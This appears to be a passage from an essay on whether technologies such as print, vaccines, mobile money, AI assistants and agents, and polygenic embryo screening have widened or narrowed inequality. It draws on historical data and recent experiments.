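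Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts that distance from Mainz can support this argument. By 1480 more than 120 cities across what are now twelve countries had presses, so distance could hardly have kept anyone from the technology as late as 1500. Zhao also ran simulations in which an outcome depended on distance from one random point on a map. Distance from a second, irrelevant point was still statistically significant 94% of the time. Dittmar had tried five other cities in place of Mainz, including Paris and Venice, and found no significant effect on growth. This gives the Mainz result some support, but the estimates for most of those cities were so imprecise that they could hardly have shown an effect. The 21% figure is therefore safer than the 80% one, although it may still include advantages that printers noticed and Dittmar could not measure.

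Print favoured cities that were already ahead, since big cities were the most likely to get a press. It also created gaps between cities that had been level, when only one of them found a printer. Seaports gained the most, even though they were less likely than inland cities to have a press. Dittmar estimates that an early press made a port about four times as large in 1600 as it would otherwise have been, but he had only sixteen such ports, and the true figure could be anywhere from less than two to nine times. He found no significant effect in inland cities.

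### Who could read

Book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, but the main buyers were merchants, lawyers, officials, doctors, teachers and prosperous artisans. Dittmar also reports that skilled workers' pay rose relative to unskilled workers' pay after a city got a press. A few poor people prospered from print. Thomas Platter, who had wandered Europe penniless, started school at 18, worked as a rope maker to pay for books, and became a wealthy schoolmaster and printer.

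Cheap pamphlets reached a much wider public. Zhao recounts that German presses printed about ten million copies in the early years of the Reformation, and that people who could not read heard them read aloud.

Reading stayed very unequal. The historian David Cressy used English church court records to count who could sign their names, a rough guide to who could read. In the diocese of Norwich between 1580 and 1700, 98% of gentlemen could sign, against 65% of yeomen (better-off farmers), 21% of smaller farmers, 15% of labourers and 11% of women. Many children learned to read but left school before they learned to write, so the figures probably understate reading, especially among women.

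In 1840, about two-thirds of grooms and half of brides in England and Wales signed their names in the marriage register. By 1900, about 97% of both did. Church schools, Sunday schools and public grants produced much of the rise before the state made school compulsory in 1880. The gap between men and women closed because the men's rate could not rise above 100%. But signing one's name is a very low standard of literacy, and the gap in secondary and university education was still wide in 1900.

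### The inverse equity hypothesis

The Brazilian epidemiologist Cesar Victora and his colleagues noticed a similar pattern in child health, and in 2000 they named it the *inverse equity hypothesis*. A new health intervention reaches better-off families first, so inequality grows. Inequality shrinks only when better-off families have little left to gain and the health of poor families is still improving.

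A simple calculation shows why a ceiling has this effect. Suppose the odds that a rich family gets some treatment (the chance that it does, divided by the chance that it doesn't) are always nine times the odds for a poor family. Their advantage never changes, yet the gap in coverage opens and then closes:

| Poor families covered | Rich families covered | Gap in points | Rich coverage ÷ poor coverage | Poor left out ÷ rich left out |
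|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 50% | 40 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 75% | 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 90% | 40 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 8.2 |

The gap in points is widest when average coverage is 50%. The fourth column falls with each row, so inequality never grows by that measure, but the last column rises because the families still waiting are increasingly likely to be poor.

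Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2018), in *The inverse equity hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on births in hospitals and clinics, using 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries between 1993 and 2015. The gap between rich and poor was widest where about half of all births were in a hospital or clinic. At low coverage, the richest fifth of families were ahead of everyone else, while above about 60% coverage the poorest fifth usually lagged behind everyone else. This fits the hypothesis well, but these births are only one kind of care, and many of the comparisons are between countries at different stages rather than within one country over time.

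The poor wait longer in some countries than in others. According to *Inequity in the face of success*, the share of births in clinics rose from 26% to 91% in Rwanda between 2000 and 2014, but only from 8% to 38% in Bangladesh over about the same period.

A gap can close quickly during a public campaign, as one did in India. In 2005 the government began a rural health programme that, among other things, paid women to give birth in clinics. *Has India's national rural health mission reduced inequities in maternal health services?* compares surveys from before and after the programme began. It uses an index of how much more likely the richest women were than the poorest to give birth in a clinic. In a group of poorer states, the index fell from 14.5 in the late 1990s to 11.7 in the early 2000s, 3.6 in 2007–08 and 1.3 in 2011–12. The much faster fall after 2005 suggests that the programme helped,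 although a ratio like this tends to fall as coverage rises, whatever the cause, and there was no comparison group without the programme.

### Vaccination

Smallpox is the clearest case of a gap that closed completely. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and rich countries used it to eliminate the disease decades before poor ones could. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, smallpox still infected more than ten million people a year, nearly all of them in poor countries. Vaccinators carried a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that a new recruit could learn to use in minutes. They charged nothing and searched for cases, so a family did not need money, schooling or a nearby doctor to get vaccinated. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977.

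Ending smallpox still took 181 years from Jenner's first test. Childhood vaccines against other diseases spread much faster once governments and donors paid for them. In 1974 fewer than 5% of infants in developing countries received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By 2024 about 85% of infants worldwide did. Poor children still miss out more often than rich ones in many countries, which is consistent with the last column of the table above.

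How health workers deliver care matters, as well as who pays for it. *Analyses of inequalities in RMNCH*, which draws on up to 349 surveys in 113 countries, contrasts vaccination, which health workers can take to a village, with giving birth in a clinic, which is among the most unequal kinds of care. Health workers can choose the day they vaccinate, but a woman in labour has to get to the clinic whenever the baby comes.

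### Statins and other new treatments

Statins, which lower cholesterol, came on the market in 1987. They were expensive at first. Patients also need a blood test and a prescription, and must take a pill every day, perhaps for life, for a disease with no symptoms. Virginia Chang and Diane Lauderdale used American health surveys from 1976 to 2004 to document the reversal mentioned earlier, in which richer people went from having higher cholesterol than poorer people to having lower cholesterol. In a passage reprinted in *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health*, they add that richer people were also more likely to take a statin than poorer people with the same clinical need.

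The drugs may not explain all of the change in direction, because diets changed over the same years and richer people may have changed theirs sooner. *Quantifying the Contribution of Statins to the Decline in Population Mean Cholesterol* attributes only about a third of the fall in England's cholesterol since the early 1990s to statins, and most of the rest to diet. The American surveys also end in 2004, two years before cheap generic copies of simvastatin, one of the main statins, went on sale in the United States. They therefore show who gained while the drugs were expensive, but not whether the poor caught up later.

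Sherry Glied and Adriana Lleras-Muney compared many diseases to test whether educated people are the first to benefit from new treatments. If so, educated people's survival advantage should be greatest for the diseases in which medicine has advanced most. They measured progress by the number of drugs available for each disease and by how fast deaths from it were falling. To separate the effect of schooling from that of family background, they used American laws that had forced some generations to stay in school longer than others. They found that the advantage was greatest where medicine had advanced most, both in death rates for 1980 and 1990 and in cancer records from 1973 to 1993.

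This supports the theory that people with more resources benefit first from medical advances, and the evidence covers more than one drug. But the study measures the advantage during a period of rapid progress, and doesn't follow any treatment long enough to show whether less educated patients eventually benefited equally. As a treatment gets simpler, its benefits should also depend less on the patient's education, and vaccines are among the simplest medical interventions.

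### Mobile money in Kenya

Kenya's largest phone company, Safaricom, launched M-Pesa in 2007. It lets people send money by text message from a basic phone and withdraw cash from a local agent, often a shopkeeper. Early users were richer and better educated than other Kenyans, but by 2014 at least one person used it in 96% of households, according to the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack.

Jack and Suri found in an earlier study that after a setback such as illness or a failed harvest, households without M-Pesa cut their spending by about 7%, while households with it hardly cut theirs. Relatives and friends could send them money quickly, even from the other end of the country. M-Pesa therefore reduced the effect of bad luck, which should reduce lasting inequality under the model of inheritance set out earlier.

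A 2016 study of M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile-money service, compared households that had many new agents nearby with those that had few. It estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty, and that households headed by women gained most. Safaricom, which runs the service, did not place its agents at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. The company kept control of the system, charged fees and became one of the most profitable in East Africa. M-Pesa probably narrowed gaps among its users while making its owners much richer.

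### Laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, aimed to give poor children a cheap, tough computer of their own. Peru bought about 900,000, more than any other country, at around $200 each. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) studied 531 rural primary schools in some of Peru's poorest districts. A lottery decided which schools would get laptops in 2009, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

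After up to ten years, the laptops had made no significant difference to test scores, primary or secondary completion rates, or university enrolment. Cueto and colleagues can rule out more than a very small average gain in second-grade scores (0.05 standard deviations). The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by one percentage point. Some of the other schools got laptops later, which could have hidden a benefit, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the difference in access was greatest.

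The children learned to use the laptops, but the skill hardly carried over to other computers, and not at all to the internet, because their schools had no connection. Many teachers received training but got no better at using computers, and they seldom used the laptops in class. The lottery gave everyone access but did not change the teaching. The amplification thesis predicts this kind of failure, but it also implies that the strongest pupils should have pulled ahead, and we cannot tell from an average effect near zero whether they did.

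Connecting schools to the internet seems to have worked a little better. Cueto and colleagues cite another study of Peru in which second-grade scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations one year after a school went online, and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. Internet access was not assigned by lottery in that study, but the results suggest that teachers may need years to learn how to use a new tool.

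### Internet access in 2026

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The largest gap is between countries:

| Share of people using the internet, 2026 | Higher group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|
| High-income and low-income countries | 93% | 32% |
| Urban and rural | 82% | 63% |
| Aged 15–24 and everyone else | 86% | 74% |
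| Men and women | 79% | 74% |

The gaps by sex and between town and country have narrowed. The ITU (2025) estimate for low-income countries was 23%. Part of the apparent rise to 32% may be a correction, because the agency revises its figures as new surveys come in.

Lack of coverage is no longer the main obstacle to mobile internet use. At least a 3G signal now reaches 97% of people. GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026) reports that mobile broadband covers 92% of Africa's population, but only 28% use mobile internet on a device of their own. GSMA is a trade body for the mobile industry, so it has an interest in pointing to problems other than the industry's networks, but ITU's figures also show that coverage far exceeds use.

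Price is part of the reason. According to ITU, an entry-level mobile data plan cost about half as much in 2025 as in 2013. The median price is now 1.2% of average national income per person worldwide, but 6.1% in the least developed countries. The UN considers 2% affordable. People also need a phone, and in September 2026 GSMA warned that the cost of smartphone components was rising sharply.

People who are online don't all get the same service. The average mobile broadband subscription in a high-income country carries 20 gigabytes a month, about six times as much as in a low-income country. 5G, the fastest type of network, reaches 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. These figures support Ting's objection to Kurzweil that quality would still differ.

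### Why some gaps closed

| Capability | Price to the user | Skill needed | Public provision | Ceiling to the benefit | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed books | Fell by two-thirds, but still high | Reading | Little for centuries | For basic literacy, not for learning | Wide for centuries, then closed for basic literacy |
| Vaccines | Usually none | None | Strong | Yes, immunity | Closed for smallpox, narrowed for others |
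| Statins | High at first | Regular tests and daily pills | Varied by country | Yes, healthy cholesterol | Changed direction in favour of the rich |
| Mobile money | Small fees | Sending a text | Little | For basic transfers | Probably narrowed |
| School laptops | None | Good teaching | Strong | None in sight | No improvement for poor schools |
| Internet | Halved in twelve years | Reading and digital skills | Varied by country | For access, not for use | Narrowing for access, wide for quality |

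A low price did not guarantee that a device would help people. The Peruvian laptops cost families nothing and achieved little, while Kenyans paid for every M-Pesa transfer and benefited. The difference was probably in the skill required. Almost anyone with a phone could already send a text or find someone to help, but a laptop improves a child's mathematics only if somebody uses it to teach mathematics well.

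Public provision worked best when officials could deliver the whole benefit themselves. A vaccinator can make a child immune, but an official who hands out a laptop cannot ensure that the child learns from it. These few cases also differ in many other ways, so they cannot show how much each factor matters. For example, the laptop trial measured school results, which are harder to change than whether a family can receive money from a relative.

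An upper limit on what a technology can provide closes the gap between rich and poor only while that limit stays fixed. Nobody can be more than fully immune to measles, so poor children can catch up with rich ones and stay level. But a person can always have a faster connection, a better phone or more education. By the time 3G had reached nearly everyone, rich countries had moved on to 5G, and the gap opened again at a higher level.

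## What AI tools have done to gaps between users

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft text or carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. An employer or a school can give one to some people and not others, so economists can test its effects more directly than historians can test those of the printing press. In many of these experiments, researchers also recorded how skilled people were beforehand, so they can tell whether the gap between more and less skilled people narrowed or widened.

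### Early experiments at work

In customer support, the weakest workers gained most from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 agents who answered customers in text chats for a large business software company. The company gradually gave them an assistant that suggested replies, built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more, while the best agents got slightly faster but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

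Suppose a weak agent resolves two problems an hour and a strong one resolves three. If the weak agent improves by 30% and the strong one stays the same, the strong agent's lead falls from 50% to 15%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, and agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains even when it broke down. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

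Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a four-week randomised trial of an AI assistant at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in early 2024. It covered 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. Agents whose customers had rated them poorly before the trial improved most, but the assistant lowered the ratings of the top fifth, so the gap narrowed partly because the best agents did worse. More of the top fifth's customers also came back within three days with the same problem. Agents handled several chats at once, and using the assistant seems to have kept the best of them away from each customer for longer.

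In early experiments on writing, the weakest writers also gained most. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang paid 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023 to write two pieces, such as press releases or delicate emails. For the second piece, a random half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. This group took 40% less time than the other half, and judges who did not know who had used ChatGPT rated their work 18% higher. With ChatGPT, people who had received low grades on the first piece wrote better and faster, while those who had received high grades kept their grade and saved about ten minutes.

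The correlation between the first and second grades was 0.41 among people without ChatGPT but only 0.14 among those with it, so the first grade was a much weaker predictor of the second for people who had ChatGPT. This was mainly because ChatGPT did the writing. A third of the people in that group submitted its first answer unchanged, and most of the others edited it only lightly. Their work scored no higher than unedited ChatGPT text.

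These models are far behind those of 2026, so the size of the effects may have changed. More recently, *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found a similar narrowing among people with very different amounts of schooling. In its experiment, 1,174 adults were given a business problem to solve. Without AI, the more educated group outscored the less educated one by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was about three-quarters smaller, at 0.139. The more educated group was still ahead in a follow-up exercise without AI. Using the tool had not closed the gap in what people could do alone, so the less educated group would need continued access to it to keep the gap in output small.

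### When users have to judge the advice

An experiment in Kenya had the opposite result. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4 assistant that answered small-business owners' questions over WhatsApp. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, 640 owners took part, with businesses ranging from farms to clothing shops. Half got the assistant, and the rest got ordinary business-training guides.

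The assistant had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If a weak business earned 100 and a strong one 300, these effects would leave them with about 90 and 345, raising the ratio from 3 to 3.8. The gain for strong businesses is less certain than the difference in the assistant's effect on the two groups.

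Strong and weak business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. According to Columbia Business School, weaker owners more often took generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could cost them money without solving the underlying problem. Stronger owners tended to choose advice that suited their circumstances.

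The main difference from customer support is probably how much judgement the user had to supply. Many support problems had come up before, so the assistant could propose a reply that usually worked, and an agent who knew little could send it. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but the system had enough examples of. A Kenyan shopkeeper with falling sales, however, got several plausible ideas and had to work out which one suited her customers, competitors and savings. Noy and Zhang's writing tasks were more like customer support, because people could describe them in a short prompt and needed no local knowledge.

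A tool tends to narrow a gap when it supplies the skill that weaker users lack, and to widen one when they need that skill to use it well. But the studies differ in country, tool and outcome, and a shop's profit depends on competitors and luck as well as good decisions. Better models could change the result, since a 2026 model with access to a shop's accounts could do more of the judging itself. David Holtz, one of the researchers, thinks human coaches could also help weaker owners use the advice.

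### Better work and better pay

Workers who perform more equally will not necessarily earn more equal incomes. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger questions the common inference that they will. If an AI assistant makes a novice as good as a veteran, an employer could pay the novice more, stop paying extra for experience, or hire fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay or hiring, and point out that companies might respond by hiring more novices or developing systems that replace them.

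*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of industries exposed to AI in which hiring for junior jobs fell while senior employment stayed level or grew. Figures for the whole economy look more stable. If the pattern in those industries continues, the novices whom AI helps most at work may also find it hardest to get a job.

The gains may also go to whoever owns the tool. In the software company's support centre, the best agents' methods were the most valuable ones the assistant could spread, but those agents improved least.

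### AI tutors

Education is a harder test for AI than office work, because students usually have to show later what they can do without the tool. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a late-2025 trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the maths classes in each school and grade. For eight weeks, students in those classes spent half their maths lessons working in pairs with Gemini, Google's assistant, which was set to respond mostly with guiding questions instead of answers. Teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions.

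Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The benefit was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation by which a student's first score exceeded the average. On this estimate, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. The trial therefore widened the gap between two such students by about a fifth, even though both improved.

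Google and Fab AI call this a common pattern in educational technology. They suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills limit what weaker students get from the tool, which is close to what the amplification thesis predicts. Students whose tutor withholds answers also have to contribute more than support agents, who can send a ready-made reply. Google has an interest in the result, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, set the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

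*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in maths spent their remedial sessions on the practice website Khan Academy, where an AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away. The students hardly used the tutor. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without it.

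The schools had removed most barriers to access, but students still had to choose to ask Khanmigo for help. Almost all of them used it at some point, but the typical student wrote to it on only one practice day in three, and in only 17% of sessions where they got something wrong. Of the messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

The Tennessee programme may still have slightly narrowed the gap between these students and their classmates, because schools aimed it at those who were behind. Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that weaker students learn less from each hour of practice on such platforms, but a tool that helps strong students more can still reduce inequality if a school gives it mainly to weak ones.

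*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course, and by a less certain 0.29 across all courses. Students with access also took much less part in their courses' online activities, so the tutor may have displaced useful work. The estimated losses were larger for students whose parents had not completed university, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and other students.

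*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the opposite average result. Instructor-designed AI tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The scores came mostly from supervised pen-and-paper exams, while the Maryland trial used final grades, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

An earlier experiment that Oreopoulos and Low describe is better evidence that a tool's design matters. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm.

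### Agents that do whole tasks

Most of these assistants leave a person in charge of each step. AI agents, by contrast, can plan and carry out a task with many steps, such as comparing suppliers, completing an application or writing and testing a program. Sharp and colleagues use *agentic inequality* for the differences in power and outcomes that may arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. They divide it into three parts:

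- Availability is whether someone can use even one agent. It depends on price, language, infrastructure and skill. Access to a model is not enough, because an agent also needs software that lets it act.
- Quality includes how well an agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, and which outside systems it can use. Two people may have equally clever agents, but only one may have an agent that can search a costly legal database.
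- Quantity is how many agents a person can run at once. Several agents can try different approaches to a hard problem, but near-identical ones tend to repeat one another's work.

Sharp and colleagues argue that AI agents differ from earlier technologies because they are delegates rather than tools. Running many agents, they say, is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. Agents can also compete directly, for example by negotiating or bidding against one another, so the person with the weaker agent may get a worse deal. They add that people with few alternatives may depend on agents most, and so suffer most when the service fails.

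Much of this is a forecast. Sharp and colleagues say that automated negotiation and large-scale delegation remain largely unmeasured, and they doubt that the levelling seen among assisted workers will continue when agents manage whole workflows. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, many participants had in effect delegated the writing to ChatGPT, and their own writing skill then mattered much less. If agents also make users' own skill matter less in longer tasks, the remaining differences may be in who chooses the right task and who can pay for better or more agents.

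### Servants and staff as a comparison

People delegated work long before AI. Rich Romans owned enslaved people who kept their accounts, wrote their letters and taught their children. In late Victorian England and Wales, more than a million women worked as domestic servants. A modest middle-class family might have one maid, while a duke employed dozens of people. Some people had nobody to delegate to, and the rest differed in how many people worked for them and how skilled those workers were. Some delegates also worked directly against other people, as when a rich man's barristers faced a poor man who had none.

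The claim that delegation creates a new kind of inequality is therefore convincing if we compare agents with phones or laptops, but much less so if we compare them with staff. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that societies already tolerate large differences in access to legal and financial advice. Agents differ from human helpers mainly in cost and control:

| | Servants and hired staff | AI agents |
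|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more helper | Another person's keep or wages | More computing |
| Limits on numbers | Money, recruitment and supervision | Money, supervision and repeated work |
| Who receives the payment | The worker, unless enslaved | Companies that supply models and computing |
| Who can withdraw the help | The worker, unless enslaved | The provider, unless the user runs the model |
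| What a poor household can get | Usually little or nothing | Often a basic version |

Private tutoring shows how much the last row could matter. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. According to Oreopoulos and Low, intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student a year, while the Tennessee programme cost about $15. Cheap tutoring helps only students who use it, as the Tennessee results show, but a family that could never afford a human tutor can now get some of the same help.

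Cheap agents can also increase the advantage of people with more money. Suppose one person can spend $20 a month on help and another can spend $20,000. If a human assistant costs $5,000 a month, the first person can hire none and the second can hire four. If an agent costs $20 a month, the first can have one and the second can have 1,000. The poorer person now has some help, but the difference between them has grown from four assistants to 999 agents.

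The difference in usefulness would be smaller, because agents repeat one another's work. If every doubling of their number adds as much value as the first agent did, 1,000 agents are about eleven times as useful as one. That gap may not matter to someone filling in a tax form, since one good agent is enough, but it matters a great deal in a contest. If each person's chance of winning is proportional to the value of their agents, as in the model of rival rulers in the section on weapons, the poorer person wins only one time in twelve.

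AI agents may also weaken the position of people who work for others. Servants were usually poorer than their employers, so their wages moved some money to poorer people. Payments for agents go first to technology companies. Free servants and employees also have some bargaining power because they can leave, strike or refuse an order. Mass armies gave some soldiers similar power. An employer who can replace workers with agents has less reason to listen to them.

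### Who uses the best models, and who controls them

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Lack of internet access limits use in the poorest countries, where only about a third of people are online. Use of ChatGPT has nevertheless grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries. Sharp and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that people can use it in ordinary language, which takes less technical skill than earlier AI tools required. They want researchers to measure the use of AI agents by income group as well as by country.

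Basic models are cheap, but the best ones can be expensive. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Muse Ember 36 points on its index of model ability. Meta's stronger model, Muse Wonder, scored 44 but cost about fifty times as much per task. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the best public models, scored 65. For many everyday jobs the cheap model may be good enough, as Sharp and colleagues suggest, but people who need the hardest work done have to pay more.

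Heavy use of agents can be very expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, more than the average person in a low-income country earns in a year. The same amount of AI costs an outside customer more than it costs OpenAI, which doesn't have to pay itself list prices.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long companies can keep an advantage. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in December that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. A three-month lag leaves users of open-weight models with 84% of the best closed model's power if models double in power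 every year, and 59% if they double every four months.

Downloading a model gives a user more control than renting one. Someone who uses a model through a company's servers is like the launderette customer in the first section, because the owner can change the service, end it or raise the price. But as Sharp and colleagues point out, people who run their own models need computers and engineers, and rich organisations have more of both. Renting is easier for a small business, but it makes the business dependent on the model's owner.

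Raschka's comparison leaves out models that laboratories keep for themselves. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, describes how each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and kept their methods secret. Secrecy is reasonable here because publishing the methods could help attackers, but it also leaves two companies and a few officials with knowledge that other people who rely on the same cryptography lack. Public rankings cannot show how far ahead these unreleased models are.

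## Enhanced bodies and children: could a gap become hereditary?

An enhancement is harder to lose than a mill or a lead in muskets because it is part of a person's body, brain or genes. A lord could lose his mill in a revolt, and a tribe could lose its lead once its neighbours had bought muskets too. Several writers argue that some enhancements would also pass to children, which would turn a gap in wealth into a biological one.

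Most enhancements do not pass to children. A vaccinated woman's children need their own doses, and a brain implant would help her children only through any money it helped her earn. The argument for a hereditary gap therefore depends on changing which genes a child is born with. Scientists can do this by editing an embryo's DNA. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019) reports that a scientist did so for two girls born in China in 2018, and that the experiment was widely condemned. Parents can also create several embryos by IVF and choose one by its genes, and American companies already sell help with this choice.

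### The caste argument

In *Access to the Genome* (1998), Mehlman and Botkin warned that genetic technology could divide society into genetic haves and have-nots and destroy the belief in equality of opportunity. Silver (1998), a Princeton geneticist, imagined the United States of 2350 in *It's not the meek who will inherit*. A tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry laboratory-made genes and control the economy and the media. The rest, the "Naturals", do low-paid work. GenRich parents press their children not to marry Naturals, and 90% of the few mixed couples are infertile. Scientists in the story expect two separate species by the end of the millennium.

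The argument runs as follows:

1. Genetic enhancements will be expensive.
2. Rich parents will buy them, and most other parents will not be able to.
3. Enhanced children will pass the advantage to their own children.
4. Enhanced families will marry one another and add new enhancements in each generation.
5. Therefore a hereditary caste will form.

The political scientist Fukuyama (2002), in *We will undermine the principle of equality*, agrees that the advantage would be inherited, and calls the genetic stamp "indelible". But he is less worried about the rich getting further ahead than about equal rights, which he thinks rest on human beings being much alike. Separate classes of enhanced and unenhanced people would undermine those rights even if both classes earned the same. One reply is that people already have the same vote despite differing greatly in health and ability.

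Silver's own case against bans weakens the premise about price. He argues that governments could not control the technology as they control nuclear weapons, because a small business anywhere could run a clinic using only small equipment and simple chemicals. If he is right, clinics should also compete and cut prices, as cotton manufacturers did.

### What parents could buy in 2026

To screen embryos for complex traits, a laboratory takes a few cells from each and reads the DNA. It then adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants into a *polygenic score*. Nucleus Genomics says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). NPR (2026) reports that a rival, Herasight, screens for health risks, height, longevity and IQ.

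Companies charge up to $50,000 for the service, according to *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies' Eye Color and IQ* (Small, 2026). According to a reader's comment on *The practical guide to superbabies*, Herasight's cheaper product costs about $20,000 and leaves out IQ. Parents also need IVF. One cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars, and Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, does not pay for it (Live Science, 2026). The premises about high prices and rich buyers therefore hold for now.

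It is much less clear that the buyers get a large advantage. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the distance between the highest and the lowest, the expected gain is only about half as large, because parents who chose at random would on average get an average embryo. If predicted scores also follow a normal curve, the company's figure implies these gains:

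| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain over a random choice |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 7.2 points |
| 100 | 11.7 points |
| 1,000 | 15.1 points |

One IVF cycle produces a limited number of embryos, and the best-scoring one may not lead to a birth. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes hopes of making eggs from ordinary body cells, which would give parents many more embryos to choose from. But as the table shows, ten times as many embryos would give less than ten times the gain.

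Independent researchers expect less. University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* puts the likely benefit at perhaps a few IQ points and one to three centimetres of height. Four points would move a child from the middle of the population to about the 60th percentile. Even this benefit is uncertain, because the scores come from studies of people now in their fifties and sixties, who grew up in very different conditions. For diseases of old age, nobody will know for decades whether the predictions were right. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* adds that intelligence has no major genetic markers, only very slight associations with hundreds of places in the genome. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers the screening not ready for clinical use, according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026).

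Herasight replies in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* that it has tested its scores for 17 diseases within families. This is a good test because siblings mostly share a home and their parents' income, so a score that predicts which of them falls ill is not just measuring family background. The test supports the company's disease predictions but not its IQ predictions.

### Literacy, loans and refusal

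The philosopher Allen Buchanan compares enhancements with earlier innovations that began with a few people and spread. *Economic Inequality and Human Enhancement Technology* (Swindells, 2014) reports his point that nobody expects highly literate countries to stop teaching people to read until the rest of the world catches up. Penicillin was once very expensive and now costs cents a dose. Some enhancements may also become more useful as more people have them, as literacy does. Buchanan accepts that people who have to wait may be unjustly shut out of work and politics, and he wants governments to fund enhancements as they fund schools, rather than leave their spread to the market alone.

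The comparison with literacy is helpful, but an adult can still learn to read, or take penicillin once it gets cheap, whereas embryo selection has to happen before a person is born. If its price took thirty years to fall, everyone born to poorer parents in those years would miss it for life.

The philosopher Veit (2018) argues in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality* that there is no evidence that cognitive enhancement increases inequality, and that enhancement might even reduce it. He cites modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that healthy people take to stay alert, which seems to do less for those who already have high ability. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that scientists know more about genes for inherited disease than about genes for talent, so genetic medicine may do the most for people who are genetically worst off. If an enhancement raises earnings, banks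 might lend people the money for it.

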